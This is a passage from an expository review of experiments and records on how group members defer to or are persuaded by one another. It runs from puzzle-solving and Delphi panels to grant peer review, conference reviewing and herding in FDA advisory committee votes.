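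One problem in the final experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds, had a correct answer that was harder to defend. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because paying €80 for a stamp that he sold for €70 looks like a loss that cancels the first gain. Of the 13 groups in which somebody had the right answer to this problem, only 8 adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. In four of those 13 groups, the children with the right answer were less confident, on average, than children with another answer. Only one of the four ended up right, compared with nine of ten such groups on the other two problems.

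The numbers are small, but the explanation suggested by Trouche and colleagues is plausible. A child who added up the payments could show that the total was €20 but could not say what was wrong with the reasoning that led to €10. Expert reviewers often face the same difficulty. They may find it easier to show that their own reading of a trial is sound than to explain what is wrong with a colleague's attractive alternative.

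### Taking the verdict away from the reasons

People who discuss a puzzle hear each other's reasons as well as answers. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) compared discussion with seeing the answers alone. In the experiment, 226 first-year students in Lyon, in twelve classes averaging 19 people, were given the bat-and-ball and Paul and Linda puzzles. Students in six classes could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answer sheets in silence.

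With discussion, the right answer spread through the class, even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had it at the start. In silence, it spread no faster than when the students worked alone. But discussion could not supply an answer that nobody had, and one class that started with no right answers ended with none.

In further online experiments, people answered the Paul and Linda puzzle and then received different kinds of information. The table shows how many of those who first gave the usual wrong answer switched to the right one.

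| What participants learned | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 5 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters' word that the answer was right | 39% |
| The same, with an argument for it | 78% |

No participants changed their minds merely because 45 of 50 people disagreed with them. This shows epistemic independence, but it isn't obviously sensible, since an answer that 90% of people give deserves at least a second look. When participants also read arguments, they switched somewhat more often if the majority was right. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

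The experimenters' word had more influence, as it should have, because they knew the answer. The 22 people who accepted it without an argument were deferring. When asked to justify the answer, only seven of them could give a complete argument, compared with 25 of the 40 people who had also read an argument. But none of the 22 gave the real reason, that the experimenters had told them. Someone who read only their written justifications would have seen weak arguments and no sign of deference. Deference could go unseen in review panels' written critiques in the same way.

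### Seeing other people's estimates

People tend to feel sure of their answers to these puzzles even when they are wrong. A reviewer scoring a proposal from 1 to 9 may be less certain, and a colleague's score may influence her more. Experiments in which people estimate unfamiliar numbers are closer to her situation.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six estimation questions, including how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve, gave five successive estimates for each question, and earned money whenever an estimate came within 40% of the truth. They could not exchange reasons, but for two questions they saw the group's average after each round, for two they saw everyone's estimates, and for two they saw neither.

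When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. They also became more confident than students who had seen nothing. To see what this means, it helps to know an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity of the estimates

Here errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true number is 160 and two people guess 100 and 200. Their average, 150, is off by 10. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise their own to 145 and 155. Both guesses are much closer to the truth, but their average is still 150, and the truth now lies outside their range.

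So if diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the individuals must on average have become more accurate. But people relying on the group may be misled if they take close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues measured this risk by how central the truth was among the twelve estimates, from 0 when it lay outside them all to 6 when it lay in the middle. Seeing others' estimates lowered the figure by about one point. Similarly, if reviewers' scores converge after they see one another's, an editor should not treat the narrower spread as new evidence.

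How much harm this does depends on where the group starts. Lorenz and colleagues note that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. On the murder question, a few enormous guesses pulled the average of the first estimates up to 838, although the true number was 198 and half the students guessed 170 or less. An average that is far too high can still help by drawing low guesses upwards. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that reproduces the Zurich results, and similarly concludes that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and how accurate the first estimates are.

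Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the students in Zurich had too little information, since they saw numbers without reasons. They asked undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions of the same sort, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. In one condition, people answered twice on their own. In the other two, groups of eight to ten saw one another's first estimates and confidence ratings, discussed them by online chat for 90 seconds, and then answered again privately. Those who chatted improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the experimenters paid them for their own accuracy or for their group's, while those who worked alone did not improve on any. On the population of London, for example, the typical error among those who chatted fell from 4.8 million to about 2.2 million.

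This result conflicts less with the Zurich experiment than it seems to, because these comparisons measure the errors of individuals, which can shrink even if the group's average doesn't change. The result also doesn't show that the arguments made the difference. The chat groups saw numbers as well as arguments, and no group saw the numbers alone. An experiment has to vary the two separately to show which of them helps. The model that Gürçay and colleagues propose doesn't involve arguments. It treats a person's second estimate as a weighted average of her first estimate and the group's median, with more weight on her own if she thinks she is better than most of the group.

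### The Delphi method

Some experiments on the Delphi method compare the effects of arguments and bare opinions. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without the social pressures of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the usual procedure. Each panel member answers a questionnaire in private. A facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without naming anybody. Members whose answers fall outside that range may have to give reasons, which the facilitator also shares anonymously. Everyone then answers again, and the process repeats until the answers stabilise, usually within about three rounds. The average of the final answers becomes the panel's judgement.

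Anonymity stops Delphi panel members from deferring to a particular colleague, but they can still defer to the majority. In the studies that Rowe and Wright collected, Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with one tie. They were more accurate than the average answer of people who never interacted in twelve comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties. But many laboratory versions leave out the reasons and give members only an average. Studies that compared feedback with just asking people to answer again tended to find that the feedback made no difference or made the answers worse.

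Rowe and Wright compared the two kinds of feedback in a 1996 experiment. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* reports that participants forecast economic and political events under several Delphi-like procedures. In one they saw the group's means and medians, in another they saw other people's reasons without any averages, and in a third they forecast again without feedback. Accuracy improved most when they saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than under the other procedures, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. People who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the truth.

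Rowe and Wright conclude that social pressure changes more opinions than information does, but that information changes them for the better. The evidence doesn't fully support the first claim, because people who received no feedback, and so had no majority to conform to, also changed their forecasts more than those who saw reasons. Some of the people who changed their forecasts after seeing averages may therefore have simply reconsidered. The second claim has better support. In Goldman's terms, seeing reasons made people more discriminating about when to change their forecasts.

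Other experiments mostly show that content helps. Best found in 1974 that people made more accurate judgements when given averages with reasons than when given averages alone. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, put 20 general-knowledge questions to two groups. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, while adding percentiles did not. The fact also led people to change more of their answers, whereas reasons had led Rowe and Wright's participants to change fewer. Perhaps people can use a fact from an experimenter at once, but have to decide whether a stranger's reasons are any good.

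Averages can sometimes help, however. According to Gürçay and colleagues, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that participants were more accurate when given either statistics or arguments as feedback than when given none. Participants also tended to move towards the majority, which helps when the majority is closer to the truth. A later review, Bolger and Wright's *Improving the Delphi process*, argues that even anonymous panellists face some pressure towards consensus, and warns that a panellist who expresses confidence may be signalling status rather than knowledge.

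More recent work separates how often people change their minds from whether the changes are improvements. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) varied group size and diversity of opinion in a forecasting task. People were more likely to change their forecasts in response to small and large groups than to medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect how much the changes improved the forecasts. A panel that records only how many members changed their scores after discussion therefore cannot tell whether the discussion helped.

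### What only one member knows

All of these experiments test how people respond to the arguments and opinions that reach them. A group can also go wrong because no one mentions an important fact. For example, three reviewers might have to choose between two grant proposals. All three know the same two strengths of proposal A. Proposal B has three equally important strengths, but each reviewer knows of a different one. Each reviewer therefore knows two strengths of A and one of B, and prefers A. If they pooled what they know, they would prefer B.

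Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Bolger and colleagues cite the classic 1985 study by Stasser and Titus for the finding that group members concentrate on the information they have in common and fail to share what only they know. Chance alone would produce some of this effect. If each reviewer has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any strength she knows about, a strength that all three know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A strength that only one reviewer knows will come up with probability 0.3, and the chance that all three of proposal B's strengths come up is less than 3%.

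Even if no one in this group defers to anyone and each reviewer judges every argument she hears on its merits, the panel will still choose the worse proposal. Confidence makes the problem worse because it affects who speaks. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson found that the only person in a group with the right answer to a problem tended not to speak up if they lacked confidence in it. The good record of lone dissenters in the puzzle experiments therefore depends on their willingness to speak up.

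One remedy is to collect everyone's reasons before the discussion starts. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend that Delphi panels collect anonymous reasons from all members, not only those with extreme answers, because people may make similar forecasts for different reasons. The written critiques that NIH reviewers submit before a meeting serve the same purpose, at least for the reviewers assigned to an application.

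### From students to expert reviewers

Because the experimenters controlled what people saw, these studies give good evidence that a sound argument causes people to switch to the right answer. It is less clear how far this applies to review panels. Most participants were students or people earning small sums online. They spent a few minutes on each question, often with strangers, and had no professional reputation to protect. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out group pressure and authority, and paid people only for accuracy. A junior reviewer who may one day need a senior colleague's support has more reason to agree with that colleague than the participants in Lorenz's study had to agree with the group average.

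Expertise could also make people better at judging what they hear. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which Jolson and Rossow ran separate Delphi panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. The panels became more accurate over successive rounds when the questions came from their own field, and less accurate when they came from outside it. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that exchanging views could improve a cardiologist's judgement of a drug's effect on the heart while worsening her judgement of the statistics.

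Expert reviewers also face questions that nobody can settle with a short proof, such as whether a paper's research question was worth asking. The better argument has less of an advantage on these questions than when a reviewer can prove, for example, that a paper's percentages don't add up. Stanovich and West found that on some probability problems, arguments for the textbook answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues point out that experts had long argued about those problems too. In a study by Levin and Druyan, children who discussed a difficult physics problem did worse afterwards, perhaps because those with the wrong answer had more sensible reasons, given what children of that age know.

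## Experiments with working peer reviewers

Several research teams have run experiments on scientists who review papers and grant proposals. The experimenters can control what reviewers learn about one another and record which reviewers change their scores, but unlike psychologists who set puzzles, they usually cannot say which verdict was right.

### Invented scores

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues describe an experiment they built into a 2017 grant competition for short proposals on using computation to solve problems in human health. Online, 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools reviewed the 47 entries, with about nine reviewers for each. They rated aspects such as feasibility and impact, and gave each proposal an overall score out of 8.

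Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", which the experimenters had invented but the screen attributed to other reviewers. The whole range lay either above or below the reviewer's own score. She was given no names or reasons, and could then change her score. In a control group of 30 reviews, the reviewer saw only her own score again and had the same chance to change it. The organisers based the awards on the first set of scores, so the experiment did not affect applicants' funding.

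Reviewers changed their overall score in 47% of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. The invitation to reconsider therefore had little effect by itself. Nearly nine in ten changes were by a single point, and all but one were towards the invented scores.

This comes close to measuring deference alone, because a reviewer who sees only a number cannot assess the evidence behind it. The experiment also removed most other motives for going along with colleagues, such as pleasing them or avoiding offence, because only the competition's staff knew who had given which score. The procedure resembles a round of the Delphi method in which experts judge real proposals but see no reasons for each other's scores. These experts changed their judgments much more readily than the puzzle-solvers in the experiment by Claidière and colleagues, who never gave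 up an answer merely because a large majority disagreed. Shifting a score by one point may be easier than giving up an answer that seems obviously right.

Moving towards the others' scores was reasonable. Teplitskiy and colleagues show that someone who wants the most accurate estimate should move halfway towards a colleague's estimate if she thinks it is as good as her own. The invented scores lay two or three points away, so by that standard even the reviewers who moved a point tended to adjust too little. But the organisers of a competition average all the reviewers' scores, and if each reviewer has already moved towards the others, the average counts some opinions twice.

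The other reviewers' stated expertise made little difference. The experiment randomly described them as either data science researchers or scientists working on similar medical topics. Reviewers changed their scores in 48% of cases when the others were described as being from their own discipline and in 46% when they were not. Both kinds of expertise were relevant to these proposals, so reviewers may have been right to treat them equally. They might also have overlooked the label, or a preference for their own discipline might have offset a belief that outsiders would notice different things.

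### Who changed their scores

After adjusting for seniority, confidence and other characteristics, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change their scores. The gap was widest on topics with few female reviewers and vanished where women made up somewhat more than half. Fame, measured by h-index, made a larger difference. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* for which they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Reviewers in the top tenth, with an h-index of 68 or more, were about 26 points less likely to change their scores than those in the bottom half.

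The experiment did not randomly assign gender or citation record, so something else could explain these differences. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), which reported the experiment together with a second one, did not include the differences among its main findings. If they are real, they affect how much influence each reviewer has on the average score. Suppose a famous reviewer gives a proposal 3 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. If the two others lower their scores to 5 and the famous reviewer doesn't move, the average falls to 4.3, although nobody has learned anything new about the proposal. Greater accuracy might justify this extra influence, but the experiment gave no sign that famous reviewers were more accurate, since their first scores were no closer than other reviewers' to the average for the same proposal.

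Reviewers were least likely to change low scores. Those who had given a proposal 1 or 2 raised the score in 24% of cases, whereas those who had given it 7 or 8 lowered it in 64%. When reviewers disagree about a proposal, its high scores would therefore tend to fall more often than its low scores rise, which gives applicants a reason to propose safe projects.

Lane and colleagues see reviewers' stronger response to lower scores as part of a general bias towards negative information. In their second experiment, reviewers judged 50 proposals on microbes in the human body, for awards of up to $50,000. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw scores below their own lowered theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, relative to reviewers who saw scores like their own. But a reviewer who has given the top score can only see lower ones. Among scores in the middle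 of the scale, where chance decided the direction, the figures were 0.63 and 0.56, a gap that could easily be luck. Comparing the same reviewer's reactions to different proposals gave a wider gap, 0.91 against 0.51, but the estimates were much less precise.

The evidence that reviewers are less likely to change very low scores is therefore better than the evidence that negative information is generally more persuasive. Holding on to a very low score may even be reasonable. A reviewer who gives a proposal a 1 often thinks she has found a fatal flaw, and a higher score from someone else suggests that they missed it. She has more reason to reconsider if she gave it an 8 because she found no serious flaw, since a low score from someone else suggests that there is one.

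### Deferring or looking again

A score shown without reasons can also make a reviewer go back to the proposal. In the second experiment, the form asked reviewers why they changed or kept a score. One reviewer's answer described deference, blaming a lack of expertise for the original score and adding "Changed to reflect enthusiasm of other reviewers". Another reread the grant and decided it deserved a 3. A third, who had given a proposal 5 and was shown a range of 1–3, lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria.

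Among reviewers who saw scores lower than their own, 85% of comments concerned the proposal's merits, compared with 74% among those who saw higher scores and 62% among those who saw similar ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that seeing lower scores led reviewers to look for weaknesses they had missed.

If so, these reviewers fall between Ruth and Omar. They looked at the evidence and could have kept their score if they had found nothing wrong. But they looked because of someone else's verdict and knew what they were supposed to find. Almost every proposal has weaknesses, so reviewers who look for them will usually find some, even when the score that prompted them to look was randomly generated. The comments are also weak evidence of what changed the reviewers' minds. In the puzzle experiments, people who had simply taken the experimenters' word for an answer wrote justifications that never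 mentioned having done so.

Score changes of this size can decide which proposals get funded. In 160 reviews, the invented range included the real average of the other reviewers' scores, so the reviewer saw roughly what honest sharing would have shown. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 of these cases and raised them in 14. Lane and colleagues ranked the 72 proposals in these reviews before and after the changes, and found that 6 of the 15 winners would have lost their awards. Counting the proposals that would have replaced them, 17% of the 72 would have had a different funding outcome. These rankings used only about two reviews per proposal, so rankings from full panels would probably be more stable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies estimating that discussion in real panels moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the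 funding line.

### Who speaks first

The reviewers in these experiments faced colleagues who seemed to agree with one another and gave no reasons. Panel members more often disagree and explain why, and whoever speaks first may set the direction of the discussion. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested for this effect at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

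ICML reviewers first write their own reviews and score each paper from 1 to 6. The authors reply, and the reviewers then read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online, supervised by an area chair, whose role is like that of a journal's associate editor. Many reviewers never join the discussion, which makes it hard to test the effect of speaking order by simply asking the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion of some papers and the least favourable to open the discussion of others. Asking only a paper's supporter to speak could help the paper by drawing in a supporter who would otherwise have stayed silent, even if the order of speaking had no effect.

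Stelmakh and colleagues randomly divided 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed into two groups. For one group, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other group, they changed only the order, asking the least favourable reviewer to open. The reviewers asked to open had a two-day head start, and nobody told the reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

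| | Most favourable reviewer asked to open | Least favourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Discussions that the most favourable reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Discussions that the least favourable reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Average first score given by the opener | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in reviewers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

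The requests changed who spoke first, but there was no sign that the first speaker swayed the others. Papers whose supporters spoke first did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points worse to 1 point better). The requests changed the first speaker for fewer than half of the papers, which would dilute any effect. Even allowing for this, the data count against an advantage of more than about three percentage points from having a supporter speak first.

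This result does not conflict with the theory of information cascades, because the conditions for a cascade were missing. The ICML reviewers had all given their verdicts in writing and could read one another's reasons before the discussion began, so the first speaker had no new verdict to reveal. The written reviews may have protected the panels from a cascade, but to show this an experimenter would need to compare them with panels that discussed papers without writing reviews first.

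The trial also tested only one kind of influence. The spread of reviewers' scores still shrank by about a fifth in both groups. Reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores a little if they had liked the paper and raised them if they had disliked it. The same results could have come from reviewers persuading one another or from reviewers deferring to the average.

A forceful reviewer who volunteers to go first might have more influence than one who speaks first on request. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1987 laboratory study by McGuire and others, in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the average of the members' earlier opinions. In a 1992 experiment by Weisband, first speakers picked at random had much less influence than those who volunteered. But the groups knew the choice was random, which may have made them take those speakers less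 seriously. The other ICML reviewers did not know that anyone had asked the opener to speak.

### Clinging to a first score

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of keeping a score when they have good reason to change it. At NeurIPS 2016, another machine learning conference, reviewers changed only about 10% of their scores after authors replied. Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good answers. Reviewers may have changed so few scores because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from an initial estimate, or because the replies were weak.

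In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations. They needed a correction that clearly improved the paper and that reviewers could not hold against its authors. They wrote a fake paper about software that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites, and put its main result in an animated graph. They then recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, to review it in one-to-one video calls, and told them the study was about animations in papers.

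Half of the participants saw the full animation, in which the software raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other half, the animation froze on its first frame, which showed a rise to only 2.23. After these participants finished their reviews, the experimenter acted surprised that the animation had not played and asked them to reload the page. The animation now worked, and they could revise anything they had written. If they anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would stay below those of the participants who had seen the full result from the start.

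The graph most affected the paper's evaluation, where the average score rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, slightly above the other group's 2.35. The average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the other group. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring in either score.

The evaluation scores are better evidence than the overall scores, which varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected and which the frozen graph had lowered by only half a point to begin with. A rough calculation from the published variances puts the remaining shortfall between −0.4 and 0.7 points, so the trial can't rule out that participants adjusted their overall scores too little. In an exploratory comparison, reviewers with low confidence in their reviews ended about half a point below their counterparts, while confident reviewers ended level with theirs. This hints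 that anchoring might affect unsure reviewers, but there were only 13 of them in each group.

Only 15 of the 54 participants who saw the correction changed their overall score. Participants who had seen the full result from the start did not rate the paper much higher, so few changes were needed. A low rate of change at a conference is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are ignoring what authors tell them.

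The experiment made it easy for reviewers to back down, because the new information was a plain fact, the fault was technical, and no colleagues were watching. A reviewer who has criticised a paper in front of a panel may defend her position harder, especially against an argument she can dispute. An analysis of the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that authors' replies had only a marginal effect on final scores. A reviewer's final score depended largely on her first score and on how far it was from her colleagues' scores.

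### Comparing panels that never meet

An experimenter can test whether reviewers persuade each other with good reasons, even without knowing the right answer, by giving the same work to several separate panels. Every panel can find the same flaws in a proposal, so if discussion brings them out, agreement should increase both within and between panels. If members instead follow a leader, each panel will agree on its own leader's view, but the panels need not move closer to one another because they have different leaders.

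Suppose two three-member panels review the same proposal, and the members of each initially score it 2, 4 and 6 on the NIH's scale, where 1 is best. If both panels find the same serious flaw, both may end up near 6. But if one panel follows the member who gave a 2 and the other follows the member who gave a 6, the panels will end up four points apart, even though each is unanimous.

It helps to know how well the panels would do without talking at all. Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their individual errors, so the averages of two separate groups should agree better than two single reviewers do. If the scores of two single reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* reviewers have a correlation of

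kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how strongly the average scores of different groups of reviewers will correlate, assuming that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the correlation between two individual reviewers (*r*) is 0.4, the averages of two pairs would have a correlation of 0.57. If one member of each pair copies the other, the correlation stays at 0.4. Discussion should beat simple averaging if reviewers share good reasons, and will fall short of it if they follow a leader.

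In 2000, Hofer and colleagues published a study of pairs of reviewers who judged the quality of hospital care. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. If the members of each pair had simply averaged their judgments, agreement between pairs should have risen too. Either the study was too small to detect this increase, or something in the discussions cancelled it, such as one member's view prevailing over the other's.

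In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues made a similar comparison with whole panels. The NIH does not let researchers watch its meetings, so they staged their own. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the NIH and divided them into four panels of 8 to 12. A retired NIH official chose 25 real cancer research applications and assigned the reviewers. The panels followed the NIH's usual procedure, with three assigned reviewers for each application and about 15 minutes of discussion for each of the better-scoring ones. Most participants who answered a survey rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones.

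Pier and colleagues expected discussion to bring the panels' final scores closer together. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reviewers scoring alone barely agreed, at 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. As a rough guide, the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that averaging three reviewers' first scores would have given about 0.22. By this measure, an applicant's score would have depended less on which panel reviewed the application if the reviewers had not discussed it.

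However, the fall from 0.08 to −0.05 is small, and the choice of applications made agreement hard to achieve. The researchers found applicants through a database that lists only successful projects, so all 25 applications eventually won funding, some after revision. When every proposal is good, reviewers have little real difference in quality to agree about. The failure to converge is more convincing because another study also found that discussion did not make scores more reliable. In that study, which Pier and colleagues cite, Fogelholm and others randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland.

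### Other reasons why panels differ

Members of a panel can agree with one another, and panels can differ, without anyone deferring about the merits of a proposal. Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rules. The NIH expects panel members to stay within the range of final scores that the assigned reviewers announce, or to say openly that they are going outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. Because the procedure encourages this deference, it is little evidence of how members would respond to one another if they could score freely.

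Panels may also settle on different standards. The NIH's scale attaches a word to each number, but reviewers must decide how an "exceptional" application differs from an "outstanding" one. Members of the constructed panels often challenged one another about this, in exchanges that Pier and colleagues call score calibration talk. One such remark gave the 2017 paper its title. According to Carnes and Pier, scores converged more in panels that spent more time on this talk (a correlation of 0.94), and more convergence within panels went with more divergence between them.

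Two panels could agree about an application but score it differently. If each panel applied its scoring standard consistently, both would still rank the applications in the same order, so the difference would be harmless. A researcher could check whether the order is the same by comparing rankings instead of scores. But if a panel renegotiates its standard for each application, the ranking will depend on who objected to which score.

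The panels may also have heard different good reasons. One panel might include the only person who knows that a laboratory method has failed before, and her colleagues would be right to listen to her. The other panel never learns about the failure and scores the proposal higher. The panels' scores could therefore diverge even if sound arguments persuaded every member. Convergence between panels would be good evidence that shared reasons persuaded the reviewers, but a lack of convergence doesn't prove that they deferred to one another.

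Changes in criterion scores are another clue to whether a reviewer deferred or was persuaded. NIH reviewers score criteria such as significance and approach, as well as overall impact. *NIH peer review*, an analysis of scores from real panels, reports that only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed a criterion score. In the anchoring trial, where a new fact prompted the changes, 14 of the 15 participants who changed their overall score also changed a category score. Some NIH reviewers may have moved towards the panel without changing their opinion of the application. Others may have adjusted to the panel's standard or not bothered to update the rest of the form, and nobody knows how common each reason is.

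Grant reviewers can agree closely even before they discuss a proposal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examines a European Union programme in which about three experts score each proposal separately and then meet to agree on a score. The experts' separate scores were close to one another and to the agreed score, so discussion changed the scores little, whether through persuasion or deference. Because no second group judged the same proposals, the scores cannot show whether another three experts would have reached the same verdict.

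### Whether the new scores were better

None of these experiments measured whether reviewers who changed their scores became more accurate. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. It is hard to avoid because nobody knows the true merit of a grant proposal, and waiting for results helps only with funded projects. The estimation experiment in Zurich showed that greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

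The scores in the first experiment were random and carried no information about the proposals, so a reviewer who followed them could have become more accurate only by luck. Real colleagues' scores carry information, and following them might help, but an experiment with random scores cannot show whether reviewers can tell which colleagues to follow.

The invented-scores data might still offer a partial answer. Researchers could use the real average of the other reviewers' scores as a proxy for the correct score, and check whether reviewers moved more readily towards invented scores that matched it than towards those that didn't. This would show whether reviewers can tell a plausible score from an implausible one, although the average could be wrong.

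A better test would use a paper for which the experimenters already know the right verdict, as Liu and colleagues did with their fake paper. Experimenters could give working reviewers a paper with or without a hidden statistical error, then show them a colleague's verdict that is right half of the time. Some reviewers would see only the verdict, and others would also see the colleague's reasons. The experimenters would measure how often each group agreed with the colleague when she was right and when she was wrong, which are the two probabilities in Goldman's right-hand factor. Comparing the groups would show how much the reasons improved that factor. Such a test would work for errors that an expert can demonstrate, but not for judgements about whether a research question is worth funding.

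## Records of real panels: drug committees and fingerprint checks

Unlike most experiments on working reviewers, the records of real panels sometimes show whose verdict was right. A recommended drug may turn out to be dangerous, or the police may find the person who actually left a fingerprint. But nobody controlled what panel members learned from one another, so it is harder to work out why they agreed.

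### Voting in turn

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine or medical device in the United States. In difficult cases it asks an advisory committee of outside experts for a recommendation. At a meeting that usually lasts a day, the company and FDA staff present the evidence, and the members question them and debate the product. The members then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, but it usually does.

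Until the middle of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn and could give their reasons as they did so. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, quote transcripts in which members openly took others' answers into account. In 2003, a member of a committee judging Ariflo, a drug for lung disease, said "maybe" and asked to pass and hear the others first. On another question about the drug, a member thought everyone should answer no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition of further follow-up.

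Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at some early meetings by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state and explain their votes only after the count. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the main reason for simultaneous voting as the risk that earlier votes would influence later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously". The agency also worried that remarks made during a vote could sway members who had not yet voted. It decided against secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion.

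Urfalino and Costa interpret the reform as letting members share their reasons while each reaches a verdict alone. Under the old procedure, members heard verdicts and reasons together, which made this independence hard to maintain.

### Counting herd votes

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) is the largest analysis of individual votes, covering 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014. When members voted in turn, 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously. Unanimity alone doesn't show herding, since members who look at the same strong evidence should often agree. To separate herding from agreement based on shared evidence, Newham and Midjord fitted a mathematical model of how members vote.

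In the model, the right answer to each question is either yes or no, and each member forms a private assessment, *s*, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. This assessment multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by

(1 + τ(2s − 1)) / (1 − τ(2s − 1))

where τ measures how reliable the members' assessments are. Newham and Midjord estimate τ at 1.26, which means that an assessment points the wrong way about 20% of the time. A member votes yes if the resulting probability exceeds her standard of proof, which they put at 0.58 on average.

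Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and a member's own assessment is mildly unfavourable, at 0.4. It lowers the probability of yes to 0.37, so she votes no. But if several colleagues' yes votes have already raised her starting probability to 0.8, the same assessment lowers it only to 0.71, and she votes yes. This counts as a herd vote in the model, because she would have voted no if she had ignored the earlier votes. After those votes, any assessment between about 0.31 and 0.56 would produce a herd vote. A member with an assessment of 0.2 would still vote no, and one with an assessment of 0.7 would have voted yes anyway.

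Nobody can observe these private assessments, so the estimates depend on comparing the two voting rules. Simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they cannot see one another's choices. When members voted in turn, the order followed the seating plan and was unrelated to characteristics such as their educational background. The order should therefore affect the votes only if some members were following the colleagues they had just heard.

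Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members took earlier votes into account, and that 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes. Herd votes were less common because most members who were willing to follow their colleagues already agreed with them or had a strong view of their own. On a committee of eleven, that is still about one vote per question, which can be enough to make the result unanimous. In simulations of evenly balanced questions, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

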